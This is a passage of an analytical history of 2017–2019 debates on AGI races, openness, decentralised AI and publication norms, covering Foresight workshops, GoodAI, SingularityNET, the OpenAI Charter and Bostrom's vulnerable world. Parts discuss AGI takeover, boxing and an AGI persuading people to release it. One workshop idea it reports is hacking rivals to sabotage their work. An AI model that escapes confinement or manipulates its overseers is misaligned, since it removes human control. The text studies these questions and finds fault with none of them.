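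He granted that an unconditional promise to publish everything could become a problem. But he thought openness in 2017 had only a small effect on alignment and a larger effect on other things people care about, such as the welfare of people alive now. He thought the danger was small for three reasons: a monopoly on AI had always been a very remote prospect, future competitors would depend much more on hardware and researchers than on access to the results of 2017, and competitors who were open with each other might cooperate more.

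His first reason also weakens the case for openness, since OpenAI's founders had wanted to share AI widely to prevent a monopoly. His prediction about hardware has held up well, but he was probably too quick to dismiss the results of 2017. That June, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. OpenAI and others built on it and became Google's closest competitors. They still needed enormous amounts of hardware, but if Google hadn't published the design, they would have had to find a different one.

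Christiano hoped to align AI systems built with existing machine-learning methods, and put the chance that his approach could work at about 50%. Constantin thought aligning such systems was the easy part of a problem that would eventually require new fields of mathematics. She expected OpenAI's visibility to lead technically skilled people to mistake that part for the whole problem, and this worried her.

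### Foresight's workshop: one leader or several

On 10 August 2017 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful future technologies, brought 22 people together in San Francisco to discuss AGI timelines and policy. Most came from organisations that study catastrophic risk, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Employees of OpenAI and Google Brain also attended, as did people from the Internet Archive and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Nobody came from a Chinese organisation, although the participants thought coordination with China was one of the most important problems.

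Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, recorded considerable disagreement about whether the world would be safer with one developer far ahead or several close together. Those who preferred several pointed to totalitarian regimes as evidence that concentrated power corrupts, and trusted checks and balances more than a small elite. Others answered that a single dominant power need not be oppressive. It could, for instance, prohibit violence between individuals and do very little else, though this reply gives no reason to expect that it would.

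The main argument against having several powers was that a brief military advantage would give any of them a strong reason to attack. Technology advances unevenly, so one power may for a short time have a weapon that the others cannot stop. If it does not attack, the others will catch up, and one of them may gain the next such advantage.

An example with invented numbers shows why more powers make this worse. Suppose each power has a 2% chance per year of gaining a decisive advantage. A power that lets its own chance pass has a 45% risk of facing a rival with such an advantage within 30 years if it has one rival, and a 91% risk if it has four. The argument fails if defence stays ahead of attack throughout, or if a victim could always strike back, as nuclear powers can today.

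The usual argument for a single leader was that it could slow down without being overtaken. The objection was that its rivals would respond. A state that expected to lose everything might threaten the leader with nuclear weapons before the leader's AGI was ready. Some participants saw a use for poor computer security, because a leader could hack its closest rivals to sabotage their work without bombing anyone, and so gain time for safety work. Others thought such attacks would be destabilising too. The group reached no consensus on sabotage or on whether a single leader would be better.

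Participants also disagreed about how quickly to develop AGI. One argument for speed was that only a few organisations were then leading the race, and an early AGI would arrive before many more could join. Another was that early AGI would run on less powerful hardware, making a hard takeoff less likely. The engineer Eric Drexler had instead proposed developing many specialised AI services and delaying AGI, perhaps for ever. Because estimates of AGI's arrival ranged from zero to 80 years, Duettmann recommended safety plans that would work whenever it arrived.

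### Corporate power and the limits of consensus

The workshop treated the growing power of companies as a near-term danger, separate from AGI. Larger companies have more data about people, which they can use to train better persuasion tools, helping them grow and collect still more data. Duettmann expected governments to become weaker relative to companies, and cited Apple's public refusal to help the FBI get into an encrypted phone.

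The paper also gives an example that points the other way. Lavabit, a small email provider, closed rather than obey a court order for surveillance. A very large company cannot simply shut down, so it may find a government's demands harder to refuse. If so, a few giant AI companies could strengthen the state instead of rivalling it, because the state would need to compel only a few firms. As a remedy, the workshop suggested that campaign groups push for more transparency about how companies operate, which does not require publishing technology.

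Participants disagreed about how much research organisations should make open-source and for how long, but they favoured a more open publishing culture worldwide and thought Chinese companies in particular were too closed. They suggested that researchers could help by making openness a condition of accepting a job. The contrast between Chinese and American companies has since partly reversed, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.AI releasing their models' weights while the leading American companies keep theirs private.

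The workshop's ideas for cooperation included a global council on AGI, an international laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI. The paper warned that appeals to the common good would not be enough, partly because of what Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse. When several people with the same goal can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If ten well-meaning laboratories have the same dangerous result and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%.

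### GoodAI asks the public

On 13 October 2017, GoodAI, a Prague company trying to build AGI, held a workshop in Tokyo on the race to build it. The company therefore had a stake in the workshop's conclusions. The 14 participants included Jaan Tallinn, who supports several AI safety organisations, and researchers from Cambridge, Tokyo and Peking universities. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership described the dangers that developers would neglect safety to be first and that only a select few would benefit from AGI.

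The participants doubted that anyone could, or should, prevent competition altogether. They preferred to manage it so that it would be "okay to come second", which in the terms of the 2013 model means lowering enmity. They thought developers would form lasting alliances more easily if they were open about their values, clear about their goals and consistent in what they did. This is strategic openness in Viktoriya Krakovna's sense. Rosa and colleagues left open how much transparency was best, and asked how openly people should publish solutions to the race itself.

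GoodAI then ran a public competition on the problem from 18 January to 18 May 2018, with $15,000 in prizes. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, 194 people from 41 countries registered and GoodAI received 59 entries. Its staff read them all and passed a shortlist, without the entrants' names, to a panel of judges. The judges scored each entry from 0 to 3 on its likely impact, its feasibility, whether the competitors would accept it, its ethics and its novelty.

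Three entries won $3,000 each. Kesavan Athimoolam wrote on mitigating the AI race, Ehrik Aldana offered a theory of international coordination, and Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified the ways of making every AI in the world safe. Three runners-up won $2,000 each. David Klimek proposed a risk-management framework, Gordon Worley a plan for self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho a guild of AI engineers. Rosa (2018) reported in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that the judges considered none of the entries a complete solution.

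Worley's plan, which he published as *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, starts from a simple game. Two companies each spend $1 trillion developing AGI, for a market worth $4 trillion. If they finish together, they split the market. If one finishes first, it takes everything. Each company can cooperate, which means working carefully towards a tie, or pretend to cooperate and race in secret:

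| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | Each gains $1 trillion | A loses $1 trillion, B gains $3 trillion |
| **A races** | A gains $3 trillion, B loses $1 trillion | Each gains $1 trillion |

A is $2 trillion better off if it races, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race, and they earn what they would have earned by cooperating, but with less safe AI. Worley wanted the industry to set up its own regulator, which would make racing cost more than $2 trillion through inspections, contractual fines, public disapproval and the forced shutdown of any AGI built outside the agreement.

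He also listed sharing discoveries between companies, but didn't explain how it would change the game. If each company received the other's discoveries immediately, neither could finish first, and the $2 trillion gain from racing would disappear. Li Gan later found the same effect in his model of laboratories that publish everything immediately. But a company that cheats in Worley's game races in secret and would keep its best discoveries secret too, so sharing would work only if the inspections worked.

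A voluntary regulator would struggle to impose a $2 trillion fine on a company that had just built AGI, and Worley recognised that the regulator might need help from governments or the United Nations, especially if armies joined the race. He also warned that the regulator could turn into a guild that kept qualified researchers out, which would concentrate control of AGI in its existing member companies.

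Turchin and Denkenberger developed their classification further with Green in a 2019 journal article, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. They argued that the team with the best theory of safety would probably not be the team that built the first powerful AI, so safety researchers should try to get their methods to every team. One suggestion was to sell these methods as a product with customer support, which might reach more developers than a free paper without support. They acknowledged that a buyer could use the same methods to make an AI loyally pursue a selfish and dangerous goal.

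They were much less sure about sharing everything else. They thought the level of openness and the number of teams both affect a race, but that it was hard to predict which way a change in either would push it. Among other things, they suggested a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would have to accept inspections and be open about their work, and in exchange would see other members' recent results. To be effective, the agency would need the power to use force, and they thought governments would agree to that only after a spectacular accident.

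### Trust, and talk of a race

Foresight held another strategy meeting in 2018, this time about coordination between great powers. Its report said that sharing knowledge of capabilities could be disastrous among evenly matched rivals, but predicted that in practice sharing would build trust. Both effects are possible in the 2013 model. In the earlier example of two nearly level teams, revealing their capabilities raised the risk of disaster from 60% to 90%. To bring the risk back to 60%, sharing would have to build enough trust to reduce the teams' enmity by three-quarters before either team acted on what it had learned.

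Two of the Tokyo participants, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, thought that the word "race" added to the danger. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. If politicians and companies believe that they are in a race, they may cut corners on safety and governance and treat other countries as enemies, which can start a real race. They suggested that researchers instead present AI as a shared project that benefits everyone.

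The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern, since the United States hurried to catch up with Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist. Turchin and colleagues also thought a race would be more dangerous if everyone believed that the winner would take everything. But changing the words does not remove a real incentive to be first, as Duettmann had noted about calling AGI a cooperative effort. The Tokyo organisers also argued, fairly, that if a race is already under way, nobody will solve it by refusing to discuss it. The warning therefore applies best to people who announce a race to win support or money for their own side.

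### Which disagreements were about facts?

Rosa and colleagues listed some of the Tokyo participants' assumptions alongside their opposites. Many of the disagreements in these two years depended on factual questions like these, some of which later events have partly answered.

One question on the list was whether AI, once it could help to improve itself, would make steady or diminishing gains or undergo an "intelligence explosion". Hoffman's fear of a race depended mainly on an explosion, and he agreed that with smooth progress people might have plenty of time to correct mistakes. Progress has been gradual so far, which supports his critics' view, but nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does most of the research.

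Hoffman and his critics also disagreed about the number of contenders. He saw two, while they saw at least six. The critics were closer to the truth, and more contenders have since entered the field. Some Tokyo participants imagined AGI as a Swiss Army knife, made of many specialised parts with different owners, which would keep power balanced. Developers have instead mostly built single models that do many different things, so a company with the best model can lead in many fields at once.

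The participants also disagreed about whether AGI would need a large, expensive project or could be reached by a small group with a few key insights. The cost of training today's leading models strongly supports the first view. But the list included a third possibility, that small groups would add their own ideas to the work of bigger ones, and distillation and open weights have made this common.

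Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Christiano counted the welfare of people alive now as a reason for openness, but someone who cares mainly about future generations would give it little weight. People also differ over how much worse extinction would be than permanent rule by a few. GoodAI's judges took a position on values by making fairness to every competitor one of their criteria, so a plan to leave AGI to one careful developer would lose marks however safe it was.

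Christiano asked Hoffman whether OpenAI would behave better than its rivals. Answering requires a prediction of what a few people would do under commercial pressure, but disagreement about it can look like a difference in values because people's loyalties affect their answers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and taken a board seat, betting that it could influence what those few people did.

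## 2017 to 2018: Proposals for decentralised AGI

Ben Goertzel did not want the future to depend on a few people behaving well. In 2008 he co-founded OpenCog, an AGI project whose code anyone could read, copy and change. In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, an online market where AI programs would buy services from one another and which no single company would control. The same year, three authors writing for the Foresight Institute proposed another kind of decentralised AGI, which would rely on secure computers and on many AIs limiting each other's power.

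### Goertzel's case for open development

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) started from the view that nobody can guarantee how an AGI will treat people, and looked for ways to make friendly behaviour more likely. They thought open development was probably one of these ways, but called this an intuition and said there were reasonable arguments on the other side.

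They did not believe that secrecy would keep AGI out of the wrong hands. Someone may corrupt the leaders of a secret project, an outside force may seize it, or a member may defect after a quarrel or for money. If the chance of at least one of these happening were 3% a year (an invented figure), a project lasting 20 years would have a 46% chance of losing its secret. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy for ever, but a weaker one against keeping AGI secret only until safety researchers have finished their work.

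Openness would also help people find mistakes. Goertzel and Pitt quoted the open-source maxim "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and added that outside theorists cannot find flaws in a design they have never seen. This argument applied well to OpenCog, which stored part of its knowledge as explicit logical statements that a person could in principle inspect. It applies less well to today's leading models, because nobody can read their weights in this way.

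Goertzel and Pitt also wanted early AGIs to learn ethics from many different people. An AGI could control characters in online games, for example, and the human players would reward or scold it. They thought an AGI that rewrote its own code in isolation was more likely to go wrong than one that kept consulting people. They noted that their approach is almost the opposite of "boxing", the proposal to limit an AGI's contact with the world by confining it.

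People can deliberately corrupt an AI system that learns from everyone it interacts with. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and withdrew it within a day after users got it to post racist messages. Wide contact with people also doesn't require open code, since the companies with the most widely used AI models today keep their weights private.

Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a community of AGIs with similar ethics would correct any member that went astray. Bostrom later doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check. Goertzel and Pitt had already conceded part of his case, writing that the community would offer no protection if one member underwent a hard takeoff and changed its values during it, though they thought the others might sometimes respond in time. They also expected the arrangement to work better if the AGIs could read each other's minds,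 which again favours designs like OpenCog.

In response to the fear of misuse, they argued that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print. They suggested that people who join terrorist groups can seldom turn published science into working technology. They admitted that they could not estimate how much protection this lack of skills gives. The protection would also be weaker if an AI could supply the missing skills.

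### The objection to a chosen few

Three years later, Goertzel (2015) returned to the subject in a long review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He attacked what he called "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that only a small group of exceptionally rational people can be trusted to build AGI. He quoted Bostrom as writing that an international AGI project might have to isolate its scientists from the world, and that all of humanity could in principle sponsor a project with a single scientist. Bostrom had presented these as possibilities, but Goertzel read them as close to a recommendation.

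Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel consulted, called the idea a "highway to tyranny". He argued that whoever had guns and money would control the few. This political problem could remain even if a careful team solved the control problem, because the state that protects the team could take its AGI.

By 2015, however, Goertzel thought a secret elite project under the United Nations was very unlikely. Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were driving progress, and he described OpenCog as a maverick attempt to move the centre of AGI development away from such companies. In a later interview with VentureBeat, he said that either huge corporations working with government agencies would control superhuman AI and everyone's data, or people around the world would develop it together. He rejected the fantasy of shutting 100 noble geniuses away to build a benevolent dictator, because he thought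 such schemes had a poor record.

Goertzel expected open development to produce several AGIs in different places that would have to coordinate. He guessed that this would be safer than a single project but called the question "open to debate". He also thought AGI was less dangerous than Bostrom implied. He saw no reason to assume that an AGI would be indifferent to the people who built and taught it, because it would not be a random mind. If he was right, careless developers matter less and monopoly matters more. This explains much of why he and Bostrom reached different conclusions about openness.

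In both papers, Goertzel also discussed an "AGI Nanny", a system with the power to watch over the world and prevent anyone from developing dangerous technology too early. This idea is hard to reconcile with his other proposals because the Nanny would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Goertzel and Pitt asked how it could come to power ethically, but had no answer. They also pointed out that a team building the Nanny might have to race against a hastier team using a copy of the same open code.

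### How SingularityNET was meant to work

SingularityNET runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that none of them can alter it alone. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a payment when a job is complete. A token is a digital coin that the blockchain tracks.

The Innovator (2017) described how AI services would use smart contracts to exchange work, agree on its value and pay each other in tokens. Any participant could create a contract requesting a task. Suppose a customer asked one service for an English summary of a Portuguese news video. If that service could not process spoken Portuguese, it could pay a second service to transcribe the video and a third to translate the text. Simone Giacomelli, one of the founders, expected a resilient economy that organised itself.

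The founders planned to supply the first services and let other developers add more. According to the original white paper, as quoted by Bitcoin Magazine, many services would run on powerful cloud computers, and others in household devices and robots such as Sophia, Hanson Robotics' humanoid. Developers would keep control of their own programs and set their own prices. Goertzel told VentureBeat that participants would also vote on how services in a given field, such as computer vision, should communicate. He hoped the network would lead to "democratically created and guided AGI".

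According to the website Built on Cardano, SingularityNET's network accepted payment only in its own tokens, and token holders could vote on changes, with major changes needing more votes than minor ones. Only votes from members whose reputation was above a set level would count. The plan also reserved a share of the tokens for "benefit tasks" and gave voters a monthly allowance of votes for these tasks. In the second version of its white paper, SingularityNET (2019) repeated that the benefits of AI should not go only to a few powerful institutions.

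The SingularityNET Foundation funded the work by selling tokens to the public, and VentureBeat reported that the sale was 400% oversubscribed. The sale took place during a cryptocurrency boom, so the demand shows that investors hoped for a profit, but not that the design was sound. SingularityNET also announced a Decentralized AI Alliance with a group called AI Decentralized to support other developers of similar technology.

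### Many AGIs on secure computers

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed that AGIs should join civilisation as new participants instead of replacing it. Their plan did not depend on a market for AI services or on publishing every part of an AGI. They argued that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies, states and machines that make requests of each other, and that it can solve far more problems than any one person can. It has no single goal. Most of its dealings are voluntary, so they tend to leave the participants better off, and it has become better at arranging such dealings over thousands of years.

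Peterson and colleagues contrasted this with the search for the right goal to give a single all-powerful AI, which they thought would require answers to moral questions that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years. Their model was the United States Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design an ideal government. The framers set institutions against each other and accepted that this would cause some gridlock. Peterson and colleagues called this approach "depessimizing" and admitted that it is harder with AGI, because the framers understood human nature and had centuries of political history to learn from.

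The plan faces the same objection that Scott Alexander made to OpenAI's: a hard takeoff would leave no time for a balance to form. Peterson and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that a hard takeoff was more likely than a slow one. They replied that anyone who can constrain the first AGI well enough to give it a good goal can also stop it from taking over. They argued that its makers should then release many copies at once, to different owners with different aims, so that none could dominate.

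This reply assumes that the makers would want to give up their advantage. The authors saw a similar difficulty in their plan for defence against nanotechnology weapons, which required several powers to deploy defences at the same moment. The first power to be ready might attack instead, if only for fear that another would, and the authors wrote that they saw no simple answer to this.

The plan also needs computers that an AGI cannot break into, because the rules that restrain one AI would run on machines that another might attack. Peterson and colleagues thought programmers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which each program receives only the permissions it needs. Their best example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which came with a mathematical proof of its security and had withstood a full-scale test attack.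 A correct proof of this kind holds however clever the attacker is.

But a proof covers only the system as described. It does not help if the chip contains a hidden trapdoor, which Peterson and colleagues thought the US government might have forced manufacturers to install. It also does not stop an AGI from persuading a person to let it out. Peterson and colleagues found it implausible that people would be so gullible and suggested experiments to measure how gullible they are, but Bill Hibbard considered manipulation the greatest danger.

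They were more pessimistic about whether anyone would adopt secure systems. The world had already built software worth trillions of dollars on insecure foundations, and they estimated that programmers were very unlikely to accept a security measure that reduced performance by even 3%. They hoped a secure system could develop alongside the old one until it was ready to replace it, as personal computers had developed alongside mainframes.

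Even if all this worked, people might have no place in the new economy. Peterson and colleagues argued that civilisation serves human interests as long as people have something to trade, and that human skills might be worth little once AGI arrives. They revived Eric Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of it would go into trusts that paid out gradually, to give people time to learn to manage it. This would provide for people who own no AGIs, which a balance between competing AGIs doesn't do by itself. But somebody would have to enforce people's rights to their shares against beings more capable than humans.

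### What blockchains might add

Peterson and colleagues saw blockchains as a possible starting point for secure computing. Criminals constantly attack them because they hold money, so weak ones fail early and publicly, and those that survive should be strong. After the Foresight Institute's 2018 meeting on great powers, Duettmann and colleagues repeated this idea and looked for other uses.

One proposal was a market that would reward safety research. Researchers who had made a small advance could buy shares that would pay out if related research succeeded. Many people could then profit from contributing to the same result, whereas a large prize goes to a single winner. The paper warned that similar markets could also reward crimes.

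Another use was cooperation between states. A smart contract can move tokens automatically, but it cannot make a government dismantle a weapon, and no contract can cover every situation. Duettmann and her co-authors therefore suggested using a blockchain only to keep a shared record that would reveal any tampering. Such a record might help with a problem in the race models, in which firms or states are slow to notice that a rival has broken an agreement. It would show only what the participants entered, so inspectors would still have to check whether the entries were true.

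Another hope was that people who had become rich from cryptocurrency would give money to AI safety, since many of them cared about privacy and disliked surveillance. This needed no new technology, and several AI safety non-profits already accepted such donations.

### Who was building AGI?

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every organisation trying to build AGI and record its attitude to safety. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise with a wider search. Both surveys used public information, such as papers, websites and news articles.

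| | 2017 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 37 |
| Type of institution | Mostly companies and universities | About half private companies, with universities second |
| Publish open-source code | Most | About half |
| Based in the United States | Most | Almost half |
| Based in China | Six | Five |
| Military connections | Few | Nine |
| Active on safety | A minority | A minority |

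Most of the apparent growth comes from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the original survey had missed more than a third of them. In 2020, 57 of the 70 were still active. Fitzgerald's team considered even 72 a minimum, partly because they had searched mainly in English.

The counts give some support to Goertzel's fear of corporate control, since private companies were the largest group and their share had risen slightly since 2017. They give less support to a fear of military control, because the nine projects with military links mostly did basic research and the authors found no sign that any government was pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum is executive director, almost all the 2017 projects were in the United States or allied countries, and all six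 Chinese projects were small.

Baum and Goertzel could draw opposite conclusions from the figures on open code. Goertzel thought each open project gave more people a chance to take part and find faults. Baum and his colleagues saw a problem for governments, because anyone in the world could continue the work. Open projects were common, but the surveys did not measure whether they were more or less dangerous than closed ones.

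The number of projects is a poor measure of risk because the projects differ so much. The largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. If each of 72 projects had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 77%, but if only four of them could build an AGI, it would be 8%. Size did not reliably predict which projects would lead the field either. The four largest in 2020 were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne, Switzerland, and only OpenAI and DeepMind became leaders.

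The surveys counted a project as engaged with safety if it publicly worked on safety or supported such work, which is weak evidence of how carefully it would act under pressure. Corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety and to say they wanted to benefit humanity. They seldom mentioned profit, though Baum and his colleagues assumed that many sought it.

### Do votes follow money?

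Anyone who can buy tokens can buy votes, so token voting tends to give power to the rich. Goertzel knew this, and told VentureBeat that a few large holders controlled Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two best-known blockchains. He said he had designed SingularityNET to prevent the same thing.

Large holders gain even more influence when others don't vote. Suppose an investor owns 30% of the tokens and thousands of people share the rest. If everyone votes, the investor has 30% of the vote. If the holders of only a fifth of the other tokens vote, the investor has 68% and can decide any question that needs a simple majority.

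Limiting each account to 1% of the vote would not solve this, because the investor could open 30 accounts. Duettmann and her co-authors described this as the Sybil problem, in which one participant pretends to be many. Voting by tokens avoids it, since splitting tokens between accounts doesn't create more of them, but it gives richer participants more power. Giving each person one vote would require proof that every account belongs to a different person. The 2018 report suggested proof of location, which would show that participants were in different places. That would make cheating harder, though a rich participant could still pay for equipment in many countries.

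SingularityNET's reputation rule could exclude untrustworthy voters, but it did not limit how many votes a respected investor had. The more effective safeguard was that the SingularityNET Foundation had to approve every change, so it could protect small holders from large ones. But this made the Foundation a central authority, and small holders had no similar protection from it.

### Who can stop a dangerous service?

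Supporters of SingularityNET consider it an advantage that nobody can shut out a legitimate user. According to Techopedia, no single entity can take away access to a service because there is no intermediary between developers and customers. The same feature would also protect a service that designs pathogens or breaks into computers.

Ethereum shows what can happen when users of a blockchain want to stop something. In 2016 attackers exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a program on Ethereum, and took about $60 million. Ethereum's developers and users then adopted a new version of its software that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues called this a "terrible precedent", because the appeal of the system was that nobody could override its rules.

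The precedent is partly reassuring for AI safety, because it shows that a decentralised community can act against a serious abuse. But the remedy worked because the loss was an entry in a shared record that the users could rewrite, and the release of a virus could not be undone that way. The users also needed time to agree, which they might not have with a fast-moving AI.

Removing a dangerous service from the market would not switch it off, either. SingularityNET's contracts and payments are on a blockchain, but the AI programs run on ordinary computers, many of them in the cloud. Cloud companies can stop the programs they host, whatever the token holders decide. If a developer runs a program on its own machines, only the developer or a government can stop it.

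### The price of decentralised computing

An AGI could escape this dependence by running on the blockchain itself, where thousands of computers repeat and check every step. Peterson and colleagues explained why this is impractical. They estimated that a trustworthy chip would be at least ten times less efficient than an ordinary one, and that computing on Ethereum would be at least 10,000 times less efficient than using that chip, for a combined factor of at least 100,000. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million on ordinary chips would cost $10 trillion on Ethereum.

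SingularityNET avoided this cost by putting only the market on the blockchain. The blockchain could therefore verify payments, but not how an AI had been trained or whether it was safe. SingularityNET also did not give small developers the computing power to build a leading model. This mattered less in 2017 than it does now, because Goertzel was betting that AGI would come from many specialised programs working together. Developers have since made more progress with single, very large models, which few companies can afford to train.

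Goertzel admitted to VentureBeat that SingularityNET was "small potatoes in the AI world" and would need an enormous community to compete. In 2024 SingularityNET agreed to merge its token with those of two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, under the name Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, but Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025. No decentralised network developed any of the leading models of 2026.

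## 2018 to 2019: From open publication to judging each release

On SingularityNET's market, any developer could offer any service, and nobody had the job of deciding whether a particular program was safe to publish. In 2018 and 2019, other researchers argued less about whether AI projects should be open and more about which results a developer should release, to whom and when.

### Alternatives to publishing everything

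In February 2017, researchers met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. A year later, 26 authors from universities, non-profits, a security company and OpenAI published the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They covered only deliberate harm that seemed possible within about five years. They left out accidents and races between developers, though they thought both important.

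"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) called AI a dual-use technology, meaning that the same knowledge serves good and harmful ends. A drone that can deliver a parcel, for example, needs few changes to deliver a bomb. The report expected AI to make existing crimes cheaper and new ones possible. In spear phishing, a criminal poses as a friend or colleague of the victim. This works better than sending everyone the same email, but it takes skilled research. If AI did the research and writing, a criminal could send tailored messages to huge numbers of people, even in a language they don't speak.

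Brundage and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully stop dangerous code from spreading, because researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks and well-funded attackers could steal the code. They thought restrictions could be more effective against less capable attackers, and suggested three approaches for further study.

One was to assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Computer security experts already do this. They may publish proof that a program has a flaw without publishing a working attack, and they first give the program's maker time to fix it. An AI developer could choose between publishing a vague description, an outline of the algorithm, or the full code with a trained model and instructions. The more the developer shares, the less skill other people need to reproduce the result. Such caution might apply to software that imitates a particular person's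 voice, which the company Lyrebird was preparing to sell.

The comparison with computer security has a weakness. Publishing a software flaw does little harm once users have installed the fix, but no similar fix can stop a convincing fake voice from being useful to fraudsters. Delaying a release therefore helps only if people use the time to prepare in some other way.

Another approach was central access, in which customers use an AI system on the provider's computers without receiving the code. The provider can ban harmful uses and limit how fast each customer can use the system, which makes mass fraud harder. But customers may reconstruct a system by sending it many questions, and honest researchers cannot examine how it works. Central access also gives the provider more power, and some people at the Oxford workshop thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

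A developer could also share possibly dangerous results only with organisations that met certain standards, such as good security and a willingness to accept random inspections. If these organisations found no danger, the developer would publish the results. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks in a similar way.

Brundage and colleagues warned that companies might use the fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. They wanted anyone who withheld research for fear of misuse to explain their reasoning publicly, so that others could judge it.

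### The OpenAI Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, which it said reflected two years of refining its strategy. It was then "all-in on AGI", as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) put it. The Charter differed from OpenAI's founding statement in several ways:

| | Founding statement, December 2015 | Charter, April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
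| What to spread | AI itself, as an extension of individual human wills | The benefits of AGI, without unduly concentrating power |
| Publication | Strong encouragement to publish papers, blog posts and code | Most AI research for now, but less in future, with more emphasis on sharing safety and policy work |
| Money | Research "free from financial obligations" | An expected need for "substantial resources" |
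| Other developers | Free collaboration with many institutions | A promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI |

The last promise, which was new, was that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

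In the Charter, OpenAI said openly that it expected to publish less, which answered two complaints from 2017. Nick Bostrom had argued that publishing code would probably do harm near the end of the race, and Ben Hoffman had complained that OpenAI was promising the public a kind of openness that its staff did not intend to deliver. OpenAI's public position was now close to the one Ilya Sutskever had taken privately in 2016.

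OpenAI's tax filings changed at about the same time. Fortune (2026) found that the mission in OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 filings included wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The programmer Simon Willison compared the filings year by year and found that OpenAI dropped this wording in 2018. The wording concerned plans and capabilities rather than code, and the Charter gave no safety reason for being less open about plans.

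The promise to stop and assist could in principle make a race much safer. In the 2013 race model, a second-placed team that kept the promise would have an enmity of zero, so the leader could take every precaution.

But the promise covers only a project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. If two laboratories are evenly matched, neither has to stop, and such races are the most dangerous kind in the 2013 model. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough. The promise would not stop Hoffman's two well-meaning teams, because each is convinced that the other is careless and would not count it as safety-conscious.

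The Charter did not answer Hoffman's main objection, that OpenAI made the race closer by competing at all. It said OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also did not say who would decide when a concentration of power was undue.

When OpenAI set up a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, it repeated that it was willing to merge with a suitable organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing. The Charter is still on its website, but the promise is missing from *Our principles*, which its chief executive published in April 2026. In it, Altman (2026) expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further.

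Altman put "democratization" first among the new principles and promised to resist the concentration of power. He wanted to give everyone access to AI and to have democratic processes decide important questions about it. The Decoder pointed out that he did not propose a world with many competing AI companies, so OpenAI could remain a central provider. In Elizabeth Seger's terms, he wanted to democratise the use and governance of AI, but not necessarily its development.

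### Bostrom's urn

Brundage's group and OpenAI both thought some results might be too dangerous to publish. In a 2018 working paper, published in *Global Policy* the next year, Bostrom considered how dangerous a single discovery could be.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

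In his main example, "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but fortunately a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but persuading them would have meant explaining the danger, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Someone who opposed the ban might have published the answer. Before long, people seeking extortion or revenge, or just curious to see the result, would have destroyed many cities.

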